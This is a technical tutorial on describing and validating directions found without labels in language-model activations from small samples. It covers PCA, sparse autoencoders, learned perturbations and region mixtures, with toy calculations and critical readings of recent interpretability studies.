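# Interpreting directions found without labels in language models when examples are few

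## What it means to interpret a direction found without labels

A language model continues a text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the surrounding text. An activation is the list at one layer, either for one token or averaged over a whole text. In current models the list often has more than a thousand entries, and nobody chose what any of them should represent.

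A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and researchers studying the inner workings of models often look for directions in that space. A direction is a vector, or arrow, along which we can rank texts from low to high. Interpreting it means describing what changes from one end of the ranking to the other, then checking that description. This is harder when the direction was calculated without labels, which are classes that people assign to examples in advance, and harder still when only ten or thirty texts are available.

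### Activations, directions and scores

Suppose a model's activations held two numbers, the first rising with how formal a text is and the second with how long it is. Real activations are seldom this simple. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single units in a network respond to several kinds of thing at once. In this example, a brief text message has the activation (1, 1), a chatty note (2, 1), a cover letter (4, 3) and a legal notice (5, 3). The direction (0.8, 0.6) is a unit vector that points more toward formality than toward length.

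A text's projection score is the dot product of its activation with the direction, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The text message scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, the note 2.2, the cover letter 5.0 and the legal notice 5.8. The score measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and moving the activation at right angles to the direction doesn't change it.

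Researchers often subtract the average activation before computing scores. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which looks for a direction that separates two languages, defines the score as z(h) = (h − μ) · d, where h is the activation, μ is the average over the dataset and d is the direction. In the toy case, the average is (3, 2), and the four scores become −2.2, −1.4, 1.4 and 2.2. Their order and the gaps between them don't change, but a score of zero now means "typical of these texts", which depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

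We can expect such directions to mean something if the linear representation hypothesis holds, which says that models encode concepts as directions. The idea dates back to early word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, that some concepts lie along directions, from a strong one, that nearly all do, and judges the weak version well supported and the strong one almost certainly false. In the best-known exception, reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the days of the week are arranged in order around a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) has since found that the days behave there like seven separate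 states, with no sign that the points between them mean anything. A single direction across that circle would still rank the days, and someone reading the ranking could probably invent a name for the direction.

Saying that a direction "represents" formality is also ambiguous. It may mean that scores along the direction track formality, or that pushing an activation along the direction makes the model write more formally. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two claims concern different mathematical objects, even when a computer stores both as the same list of numbers. If we measure the toy model's second coordinate in units ten times smaller, every difference between two activations grows tenfold in that coordinate, but the weight that reads the coordinate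 must shrink tenfold to give the same score.

### Directions with and without labels

In the supervised case, somebody chooses the concept first. For example, they might collect positive and negative film reviews, label them, and subtract the average activation of the negative reviews from that of the positive ones. The labels fix the intended meaning of the resulting direction but don't guarantee that it has that meaning. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, detect correlations and can succeed on activations that play no part in the model's output. Even so, researchers have a definite claim to test, though the method finds only what somebody thought to look for.

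A direction found without labels comes with no claim about what it represents. The two common sources of such directions are principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) had a model answer one prompt 30 times, averaged the activations over each answer, and computed the two leading principal components of the 30 averages. The calculation used no style labels. A second language model then read text from the two ends of each direction and supplied one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm". For the best of the four models they tried, 72.8% of these words matched a style control that human annotators had independently asked for, by a fairly loose measure of similarity in meaning.

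Finding directions without labels is appealing because it can reveal things nobody would have listed. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) turned such directions into sliders for a writing tool. All 16 people who tried it agreed that the sliders covered qualities they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes.

A direction found without labels has no name and usually no natural sign. A principal component marks the line of greatest spread, and either end of that line can be called positive. *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) shows that if v is an eigenvector of a matrix, so is −v. In the toy case, (−0.8, −0.6) fits the data as well as (0.8, 0.6) but reverses the ranking, which puts the legal notice at the bottom. Software may return either vector, so repeating the same analysis can appear to reverse the result.

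Researchers choose a direction's sign after finding the direction. Mallavarapu and Gu name the direction and then flip it if necessary, so that higher scores mean more of the named quality. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ends separately, using 12 texts for each. This seems safer, because the end opposite "formal" may be poetry or computer code rather than "informal" text. To compare two directions, one can take the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, as *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) recommends. This value is 1 if the directions are the same or opposite, and 0 if they are at right angles.

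The direction may also be a mixture of concepts. The arrow (0.8, 0.6) combines formality and length by construction, so no single word describes it accurately. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) argues that whether a network's representations line up with single concepts or with combinations of them depends on the process that generated the data and on the network's capacity, so a researcher cannot count on finding single concepts. In practice, this varies by model. When Mallavarapu and Gu ran their procedure on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the share of matching words fell to 35.3%, and the leading directions were mixed with answer formatting. Even a good name can be incomplete. Users of the writing tool gave the accuracy of the sliders' names a median of 5 out of 7, but were less sure that a slider changed only what its name described (4.5, not reliably above the midpoint).

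The distinction between directions found with and without labels is less sharp than the terms suggest. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses contrast pairs, which are texts identical except for one chosen difference, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and finds the dominant direction among the differences. Swapping the two sentences turns a difference d into −d, but the calculation uses only the products d dᵀ, in which the minus signs cancel. The method would therefore recover the same line even if the labels "true" and "false" were shuffled within every pair. Labels still play a part beforehand, because whoever wrote the pairs had to know the facts, and afterwards, when they are used to choose the sign and score the result.

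Even well-made pairs do not determine what the strongest direction will be. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative pairs with negated ones, the strongest direction had a cosine of 0.157 with the general truth direction and 0.959 with a "polarity" direction, along which true and false statements differ one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. Someone who knew only that the pairs differed in truth would very likely have mistaken the strongest direction for the truth direction.

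### Three ways for examples to be few

"We had thirty examples" can mean quite different things in this work, and the remedy for one shortage does little for another.

A direction found from only a few texts is unstable. Thirty activations span at most 29 dimensions once their average is subtracted, in a space that has thousands. The direction of greatest spread must lie within that small subspace, and another thirty texts would give a different one. Mallavarapu and Gu checked stability by repeating their sampling nine times for each prompt, and report that the one-word names recurred 82.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the names are stable but weaker evidence that the vectors are, because the comparison was between words.

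A direction may also be computed from millions of texts but described by someone who has read only a few of them. The vector is then stable, but the description is unreliable. A dozen top-scoring texts will share a topic, tone, length and style of punctuation, and the reader picks one of these. Sharkey and colleagues note that this kind of reading often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Shafran and colleagues let their human and machine annotators answer "no pattern", but both rarely did. This may be because the patterns were real, or because a reader can nearly always find one in twelve texts.

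Finally, there may be few texts to define the human concept we compare the direction with. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study a supervised method that trains a classifier to tell examples of a concept from random examples, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Random examples are easy to collect, but concept examples need annotation, and one widely used image collection has only about 50 for a typical concept. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the theorem holds the concept examples fixed. If all 50 examples of "formal writing" are letters from lawyers, a larger N brings the direction closer to something about lawyers' letters. An unsupervised direction that does track formality might then fail to match the supervised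 one, however precisely the latter is estimated.

### Random error and confounds

Random error is the part of a result that depends on which texts happen to be in the sample. Its variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of texts, so four times as many texts halve the typical error. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) compares directions for different languages computed from 100 sentences with those computed from 1,000. Even for the language with the lowest agreement in each model, the average cosine between the two was about 0.86 in one model and about 0.96 in others. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reports a similar result for Arabic dialects, where extra examples mainly smoothed the direction without changing where it pointed. Both papers used labels and fairly plain contrasts, so a subtler concept may well need more text.

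A confound is a property that varies with the supposed concept in the data and could explain the direction instead. A common example is a collection in which all the formal texts are also long, as in the toy example. The table gives scores for the four original texts and two new ones along three candidate directions.

| Text | Activation | Formality only (1, 0) | Length only (0, 1) | Mixture (0.8, 0.6) |
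|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Chatty note | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Cover letter | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Legal notice | (5, 3) | 5 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Long ramble to a friend | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
| One-line formal reply | (5, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |

On the first four texts, all three candidates place the informal pair below the formal pair, so "formality" looks like a good description of each, even the one that measures only length. Ten thousand more short messages and long notices would not help distinguish the candidates. They would make the direction more stable, which would make a wrong name more persuasive. To tell the candidates apart, a researcher has to find or write texts like those in the last two rows.

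The same worry applies to real results. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for answer length or for formatting such as bullet points, and that some of their directions may partly track these. Their nine repetitions cannot rule this out, since each used the same model and prompts. The choice of data can also create a direction. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* reports that the leading principal component of a list of words partly tracked how pleasant the words are, because whoever sampled the list had made sure that it ranged from unpleasant to pleasant. For image models, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that the choice of dataset changed the explanations so much that they hold only for images like those in the dataset. A direction in a language model can likewise track its concept in one kind of text but not in others.

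More data reduces one kind of error but not the other, so the work has a natural order. A researcher first finds a direction in whatever text is available, describes it from examples, and asks how much such a small sample can show. The description is still a hypothesis at that point, though Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly treated such hypotheses as conclusions. The researcher next checks the description on new text, then on other datasets. Planting a known feature tests whether the method can find it. The researcher then tries to separate the concept from length, format and other properties that occur with it, and does experiments that change the activations while the model runs. The researcher decides what to claim last, because that depends on which of these tests the description has passed.

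## Finding a direction from a small amount of text

Every method for finding directions without labels maximises or minimises some quantity, and the choice of quantity strongly affects which directions it finds. A method that maximises variance tends to return whatever differs most between the texts, which may only be their length or layout. The results of a method that represents each activation with a few units from a dictionary depend on which properties were common in the text used to learn the dictionary. Knowing how a direction was found helps with interpreting it later, because the method makes some descriptions likely before anyone has read an example.

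### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table with one row per text and one column per entry of the activation. We subtract the average activation from every row, which centres the cloud of points on zero. The score of text i is xᵢ · v, the projection of its centred activation xᵢ onto a unit vector v. The first component is the v that maximises the variance of the scores, (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · v)², where n is the number of texts. To find the second component, we repeat the search among vectors at right angles to the first. *PCA-Plus*, a paper on biological data, compares the cloud to a cigar, with the first component running along its length.

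This procedure does not take meaning into account. Suppose again that each activation has two entries, tone (higher is more formal) and length, in that order, and that we have four new texts.

| Text | Activation | After centring | First component score | Second component score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message to a friend | (2, 1) | (−1, −4) | −4.1 | −0.6 |
| Long letter to a friend | (2, 7) | (−1, 2) | 1.9 | −1.2 |
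| Short official notice | (4, 3) | (1, −2) | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| Contract | (4, 9) | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 0.6 |

The variance is 1 for tone and 10 for length, and their covariance is 1. The first component is about (0.11, 0.99), which is nearly pure length, and accounts for 92% of the total variance. It ranks the letter to a friend above the official notice. Tone appears only in the second component, (0.99, −0.11). But a reader who saw only the two extremes of the first component, a text message and a contract, might well call it formality.

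Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1, but the first component then becomes (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of tone and length rather than tone alone. The first component therefore depends on the units in which the model stores each property.

Pairing the texts helps more. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists a common recipe, much like Vicidomini's, that takes the first principal component of the differences within contrast pairs as the direction. In the example, we could pair the message with the notice and the letter with the contract. Both differences are (2, 2). We have to skip the centring step here because it would reduce the two identical differences to zero. Pairing removes the effect of the large gap in length between the message and the letter. But the formal text in each pair is also two units longer, so the recipe returns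 (0.71, 0.71), which still mixes tone with length.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which LLaMA-2-7B-Chat answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with the first principal component removed from its activations at one middle layer. The meaning of 87% of the answers stayed the same. In 62% of cases the change was to template wording, such as an opening "Sure! Here is the response", and 17% of answers didn't change at all. The largest source of variance at that layer was apparently the format of the reply. In the paper's illustrated example, the model's reasoning changed only when the first three components were removed together.

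The first component can also capture the distinction a researcher is interested in. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) used one group of questions that call for reasoning and another that call for recall. The first component captured most of the difference between the two groups' average activations. PCA doesn't use group labels, but building a dataset from two contrasting halves makes that contrast a large source of variance. With few texts, what varies among them is probably the most useful thing a researcher can control. The style study by Mallavarapu and Gu used thirty answers to a single prompt, which keeps the topic roughly constant and makes the first component more likely to capture style.

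Thirty texts give at most 29 dimensions because the activations are centred. Centred activations add up to zero, so the last one is always minus the sum of the others and adds no new dimension. For the same reason, n texts give at most n − 1 components. *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components* gives the general rule that the number of components cannot exceed the rank of the centred table.

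The 29 components of thirty texts together account for all the variance among those texts, even if the activations are pure noise, so a large share of "explained variance" is weak evidence of structure. A property that never varies in the sample can't appear in any component. Unusual texts strongly affect the components because variance squares distances. Suppose nine texts lie about one unit from the average and a tenth, which contains a block of computer code, lies four units away. The tenth supplies 16 of the 25 units of squared distance, so the first component will point roughly toward that text.

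### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In the standard version, the encoder, decoder and loss are:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f holds the values of the latents, which are the units of the dictionary. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Each latent's direction is its column in W_dec, which researchers usually keep at length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either zero or positive, and its direction has a definite sign, unlike that of a principal component. The first term of the loss penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.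 The autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active for each token.

The penalty favours directions that can rebuild common activations with a small sum of latent values, and these directions need not represent single concepts. The cover letter in the earlier example had the activation (4, 3). A dictionary with separate latents for formality, (1, 0), and length, (0, 1), rebuilds it exactly with values of 4 and 3, giving a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary with one latent along the mixture (0.8, 0.6) also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If formal texts in the training corpus are mostly long, the loss favours the mixture. A latent can therefore combine concepts that are confounded in the corpus, however large the corpus is.

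Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more text than PCA. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. The smaller amounts were often enough to reconstruct activations well, but individual latents needed more text to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same closest counterpart in the 500-million-token version. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47%. Latents matched below that threshold could have little in common. In one moderately aligned pair, one latent's description was about medical topics and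 the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

More text would not fix all of this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and the same data, changing only the random starting values. The two shared only 30% of their latents. The models and methods differ, so the 29% and the 30% aren't directly comparable, but a low match rate doesn't necessarily mean that the corpus was too small. It seems safer to treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the space, as Paulo and Belrose do.

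A researcher with thirty texts will normally use a dictionary that somebody else has trained. The thirty texts serve only to select latents, for example those that are much more active on one group of texts than on another. The directions themselves don't vary with the sample, but the selection from tens of thousands of them does. A concept that was rare in the dictionary's training text may also have no latent of its own.

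In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the activations of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text for one and conversations with chatbots for the other. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They also computed the model's "refusal direction" from 64 contrast pairs, by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. They then ranked each autoencoder's latents by how much their average values differed between the two kinds of request, and measured how well the top few could rebuild the refusal direction.

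More than 32 latents from the web dictionary were needed to outperform a single latent from the chat dictionary. The leading chat latents were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the leading web latents was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Standard measures of quality barely reflected this gap, since the web dictionary still explained 75% of the variance on chat text, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. Someone with only the web dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal.

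Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text to get their own latent in a dictionary of 32,768, whereas general writing about harm is common. The web dictionary did contain a latent for words such as "bomb". They also trained autoencoders on the base model, the version before chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the text mattered more than the version of the model. They used one small model and trained only one autoencoder per condition, which is a real weakness because latents change so much between training runs. A much larger dictionary might have room for rarer concepts, but they did not test this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a dictionary about 64 times as large, with 2.1 million latents, which was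 trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and then applied to chat conversations.

Developers have responded by adapting dictionaries to chat. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each autoencoder trained on a base model has a version finetuned for the chat model. Finetuning may not be enough. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, found that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in requests better than latents did, and that finetuning on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A single latent could not fit even the training examples, though about twenty together could. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* likewise found no consistent gain from adding latents to simpler methods. Both comparisons used concepts that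 already had labels, so they are a good reason to use a probe when the concept is known, but weaker evidence about how useful latents are for exploring when it is not.

The amount of text each activation covers also matters. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in June 2026 trained two autoencoders on the same chat data, one on the activation of each token and one on averages over whole turns of conversation. When they tried both on a turn in which the model gets a number puzzle wrong, the strongest per-token latents were mostly about arithmetic and digits. In general, the autoencoder trained on averages captured more of a conversation's high-level character. A per-token autoencoder may therefore be a poor choice for studying tone or honesty, even if it was trained on suitable text.

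### Learned perturbations

PCA needs at least two texts, since a single activation becomes zero after centring. A learned perturbation can work with one prompt, because it compares two runs of the model instead of two texts. In the first run, the model processes the prompt as usual. In the second, the researcher adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer and measures how far the activations at a later layer move. An optimiser then adjusts θ to make that movement as large as possible:

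maximise Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Zₜ(θ) is the later activation at token t when θ has been added, and Zₜ(0) is the activation without it. We fix the length of θ at R because otherwise the optimiser could usually increase the change in activations just by making θ longer. With several prompts, we sum the same quantity over all of them. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 concentrates the change on fewer tokens.

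This method tends to find directions that the rest of the network is sensitive to, whether or not texts vary much along them. Suppose that later layers multiply tone by 5 and leave length unchanged. A θ of length 1 moves the later activation by 5 if it points along tone and by only 1 if it points along length, so the method picks tone, which PCA ranked second. This linear case has a single best line. Real networks are not linear, and the optimiser finds different vectors from different random starting points. Repeated runs can therefore produce a few dozen vectors, with each new one required to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

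In a test on the base version of Qwen-1.8B, the single training prompt contained an example arithmetic problem with the answer given immediately. With no vector added, the model copied this style and solved 11% of similar problems with different numbers. Of 32 learned vectors, 7 led the model to work through the problem step by step, although the training objective didn't include reasoning or accuracy. One of those seven raised accuracy on the new problems to 63%, which shows that its effect wasn't confined to the training prompt, though this figure isn't an average across vectors.

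The length R needs some tuning, because the output hardly changes if R is too small and becomes gibberish if it is too large. The direction matters too, since random vectors of the same length as the useful ones mostly led to slight rewording. Even on a prompt where the method works, many of the learned vectors do nothing interesting, so somebody has to read the outputs to find the useful ones.

Adding θ may produce activations that no ordinary text would produce. In that case, the vector's effect shows something the model can be made to do, but not necessarily how it normally handles text. A quick first check is to compute projection scores on θ for a set of ordinary texts. If the scores barely vary, θ is a poor candidate for describing differences between those texts, even if adding it changes the output greatly.

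### When no single direction fits

A direction from any of these methods is supposed to mean the same thing throughout activation space, but it may not. Suppose a collection contains emails, which vary mainly in politeness, and poems, which vary mainly in rhyme. The first component from PCA on the whole collection will probably separate emails from poems, and later components may mix the more interesting variation in politeness and rhyme.

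A mixture of factor analysers, the method that Shafran and colleagues apply to language models, divides the space into regions and gives each region directions of its own. It models an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖ z + ε

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few local directions, z says how far the activation lies along each of them, and ε is noise. Training adjusts the regions and their directions together so as to make the observed activations as probable as possible. In one region of Llama-3.1-8B, the centre corresponds to genres of film and fiction in general, and the local directions separate fantasy, television series and detective stories. Other regions are much narrower, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts.

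Even here, a concept may span several regions. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. The theme "emotions", for instance, covered a cluster of regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. The local directions also have a worse version of PCA's sign problem. Rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves doesn't change the fit, so the data determine the subspace that the columns span but not the individual directions within it.

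Whether the added complexity helps depends on the property. Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether changing part of an activation changes one chosen fact about a place. They used labels to select the relevant part. For continents in Gemma-2-2B, the mixture scored 85.7, against 71.7 for an SAE and 70.0 for PCA. The region centres alone did just as well, which suggests that the continent depends mostly on which region an activation falls in. On multiple-choice questions, where the method has to isolate the position of the right answer, using only the centres cut the score from 80 to 39. In Llama-3.1-8B, PCA beat the full mixture on the multiple-choice task, 74.3 to 70.5.

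### Matching the method to the amount of text

With one or a few prompts, learned perturbations are the natural choice if the researcher can run and modify the model. With about ten to a few hundred texts, PCA is the obvious starting point, and it works better if the texts differ in few ways. Contrast pairs are worth writing if someone can say how the two texts in each pair should differ. Contrast-consistent search also needs such pairs, because it looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

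A thousand short passages can be enough to produce directions that track many grammatical properties. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of simple stories and computed the first 25 principal components at each of the 18 layers of Gemma-3-270M. For each of 14 grammatical properties of the next word, Lin chose the best component using half of the passages and tested it on the other half, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best component scored 0.96 for nouns but only 0.72 for plurals. Lin used grammatical labels to pick these components out of the 450. Someone without labels would have had to read examples for each component and guess what it represented.

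Lin's own method did better on 13 of the 14 properties, scoring 0.99 for nouns and 0.80 for plurals. It ranks texts by their similarity under the empirical neural tangent kernel, which treats two texts as alike if small changes to the model's weights would alter its predictions for both in similar ways. Like a learned perturbation, the method uses what affects the output as well as how activations are spread out. Lin tested one small model on very simple prose and did not check whether changing the activations along these directions changes what the model writes.

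Those passages come to about 65,000 tokens, which Lin thinks is probably too few to train an SAE. The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that even 50 million tokens are too few for individual latents to be reproducible. Mixtures of regions also need a lot of text. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activations, only about 3,000 per region in their largest models. With a small sample, SAEs and mixtures are practical only if someone has already trained them, and it helps to find out what text they were trained on before relying on them. If the only available dictionary was trained on web pages and the thirty texts are chat transcripts, running PCA on the transcripts as well makes sense, because the dictionary may have no latent for what separates them.

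## Describing a direction from its examples

A direction is a list of numbers whose meaning we can't read directly, so to describe it we need something readable that depends on it. This could be existing texts ranked by their scores on the direction, new text that the model writes while someone pushes its activations along the direction, or a list of roles or traits that have directions of their own. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to put activations into words. All of these methods can produce a fluent description of almost anything, so how much to trust a description depends largely on what the person or model writing it saw.

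### Which examples to read

The usual way to describe a latent is to collect its top-activating examples, mark the words on which it is active, and ask a person or a language model what the examples have in common. The pattern is often clearest where the latent is most active, and a dozen short extracts take only a few minutes to read. But the top examples may show only part of what the latent responds to. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". If the top examples all contain "don't", the reader will leave "won't" out of the description, making it too narrow. A reader who ignores the preceding word will make the description too broad by including every use of "stop".

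Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of examples matters. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from a set of 32-token extracts with the active words marked. Some sets held only the extracts where the latent was most active, some held random extracts from anywhere it was active, and some held extracts from each part of the range, from weak to strong. Llama then used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The table gives median scores, and guessing would score about 0.5.

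| What the describer saw | Recognising active extracts | Recognising active words |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random examples | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Examples from each part of the range | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 10 examples | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 examples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 40 examples | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 60 examples | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Examples from across the range did slightly better than top examples, and forty did slightly better than ten. On a third measure, which compares the description with the extracts by similarity of meaning, top examples scored higher. These gaps are small compared with the differences between latents. With examples from each part of the range, the middle half of the latents had scores from 0.64 to 0.85 for recognising extracts. The choice of describer also made little difference. Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human all scored 0.74 or 0.75, though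 the human described only 100 latents.

The choice of examples can greatly affect the description of a single latent. From the top examples of one latent, the describer concluded that it represented a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting description was correct for 93% of extracts, up from 74%. The extracts also included "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, so the latent may respond to the letters "buff", which neither description mentions. For another latent, the top examples worked better. They led the describer to "food" (89%), while the whole range led it to a vague description of prepositions and articles that did little better than guessing (54%). It seems sensible to form a hypothesis from the top examples and then check examples further down the range to see where it fails.

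The result for ten examples is less encouraging for small samples than it looks, because those ten came from a search through 10 million tokens. Someone with only thirty texts has no such pool, but can read all thirty in order of score. This makes it easy to notice when a component merely separates one unusual text from the rest, such as one with a block of code. Someone who read only the extremes might mistake this for a gradual change from prose to code.

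Reading both ends is particularly useful for a principal component, because both carry information. A latent is zero on most texts, so its low end is just everything else. Suppose a component's three highest texts are a contract, a court ruling and a solicitor's letter. They are formal, long and about law, and any of these could be the description. If the three lowest are a tweet about a trial, a joke about lawyers and a chat between two law students, we can rule out the topic, because both ends are about law, but not length, because the low texts are all short.

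Some directions are hard to describe from any selection of inputs. EleutherAI found a latent in the model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. It had a much clearer effect on the output, where it raised the probability of "she", "her" and "herself" as the next word. Paulo and colleagues developed a method that uses such effects. They added a latent's direction to the activations at the end of ten prompts and gave the describer the words whose probability rose most. This method suits directions that mainly influence what comes next. The describer only has to find a pattern in the output, which may be simpler than the pattern in the inputs.

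### Steering text toward both ends

The study of style by Mallavarapu and Gu extends this idea from single words to whole answers. For each of 20 prompts, which asked for scenes, dialogue, personal reflections and workplace messages, they sampled 30 answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more varied. They took the first two principal components of the averaged activations at the second-to-last layer, and had the model write again while adding one of them to its activations:

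h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the component scaled to length 1, and α is +0.6 for one end and −0.6 for the other. The researchers chose 0.6 because the text stayed coherent up to about 0.75 and could become repetitive or ungrammatical beyond that. They asked a small Llama model to compare the texts from the two ends and give the most prominent stylistic difference in exactly one word, without naming the subject matter.

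Steering has advantages when examples are few. Both texts answer the same prompt, so their topic hardly varies, and steering exaggerates a difference that might be faint in the original 30 answers. But the instructions to the judge don't allow answers like "mostly length" or "no clear difference". In the paper's main illustration, a message celebrating a project launch begins "Hey Team!" at one end and "Greetings esteemed colleagues" at the other, and the judge chose "formality". That is a reasonable description, but the messages also differ in length. The casual one has 40 words, and the formal one has 72 before it breaks off in mid-sentence.

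To evaluate the words, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight annotators which stylistic "sliders" they would like for each prompt. The annotators named 3.9 on average. A word from the judge matched a request if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 in an embedding model, which places phrases with similar meanings close together. For Qwen3.5-4B, the best of the four models, 72.8% of the 40 directions (two per prompt) matched a request (precision), and the two directions covered 43.6% of an annotator's requests (recall). Recall could not have reached 100%, because two directions can cover at most half of four requests. The maximum possible recall, averaged over annotators and prompts, was 51.7%, so the method's recall was about 84% of the maximum.

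These results are good, but the match is loose. In one run that Mallavarapu and Gu examined more closely, precision was 62.5% at the usual threshold, 40% at a threshold of 0.80, and 25% when the words had to be identical. Eight annotators with 3.9 requests each produce about 31 requests per prompt, so a common word like "formality" has many chances to match one of them. Scoring the words for one prompt against the requests for another would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

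The annotators also rated how well the steered texts fitted the judge's words, and 75.6% of the 320 ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. This only partly supports the descriptions, because the annotators were given the words and didn't rate any wrong ones for comparison. Someone who reads the two launch messages and is shown the word "formality" will probably agree that it fits, but might also have agreed with "pomposity" or "wordiness".

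The 82.5% rediscovery rate over nine repetitions has a similar weakness, because it is based on comparing words rather than vectors, again at the 0.65 threshold. A judge that often uses the same few words would raise this rate even if the vectors differed between runs. Computing the absolute cosine between components from different runs would have been easy and more informative.

The paper also doesn't report trying random directions. A judge that has to name the most prominent difference between two texts will name one for almost any pair, including two ordinary answers to the same prompt. Without results for random directions, we can't tell how much of the 72.8% comes from the components and how much from the judge and the loose matching.

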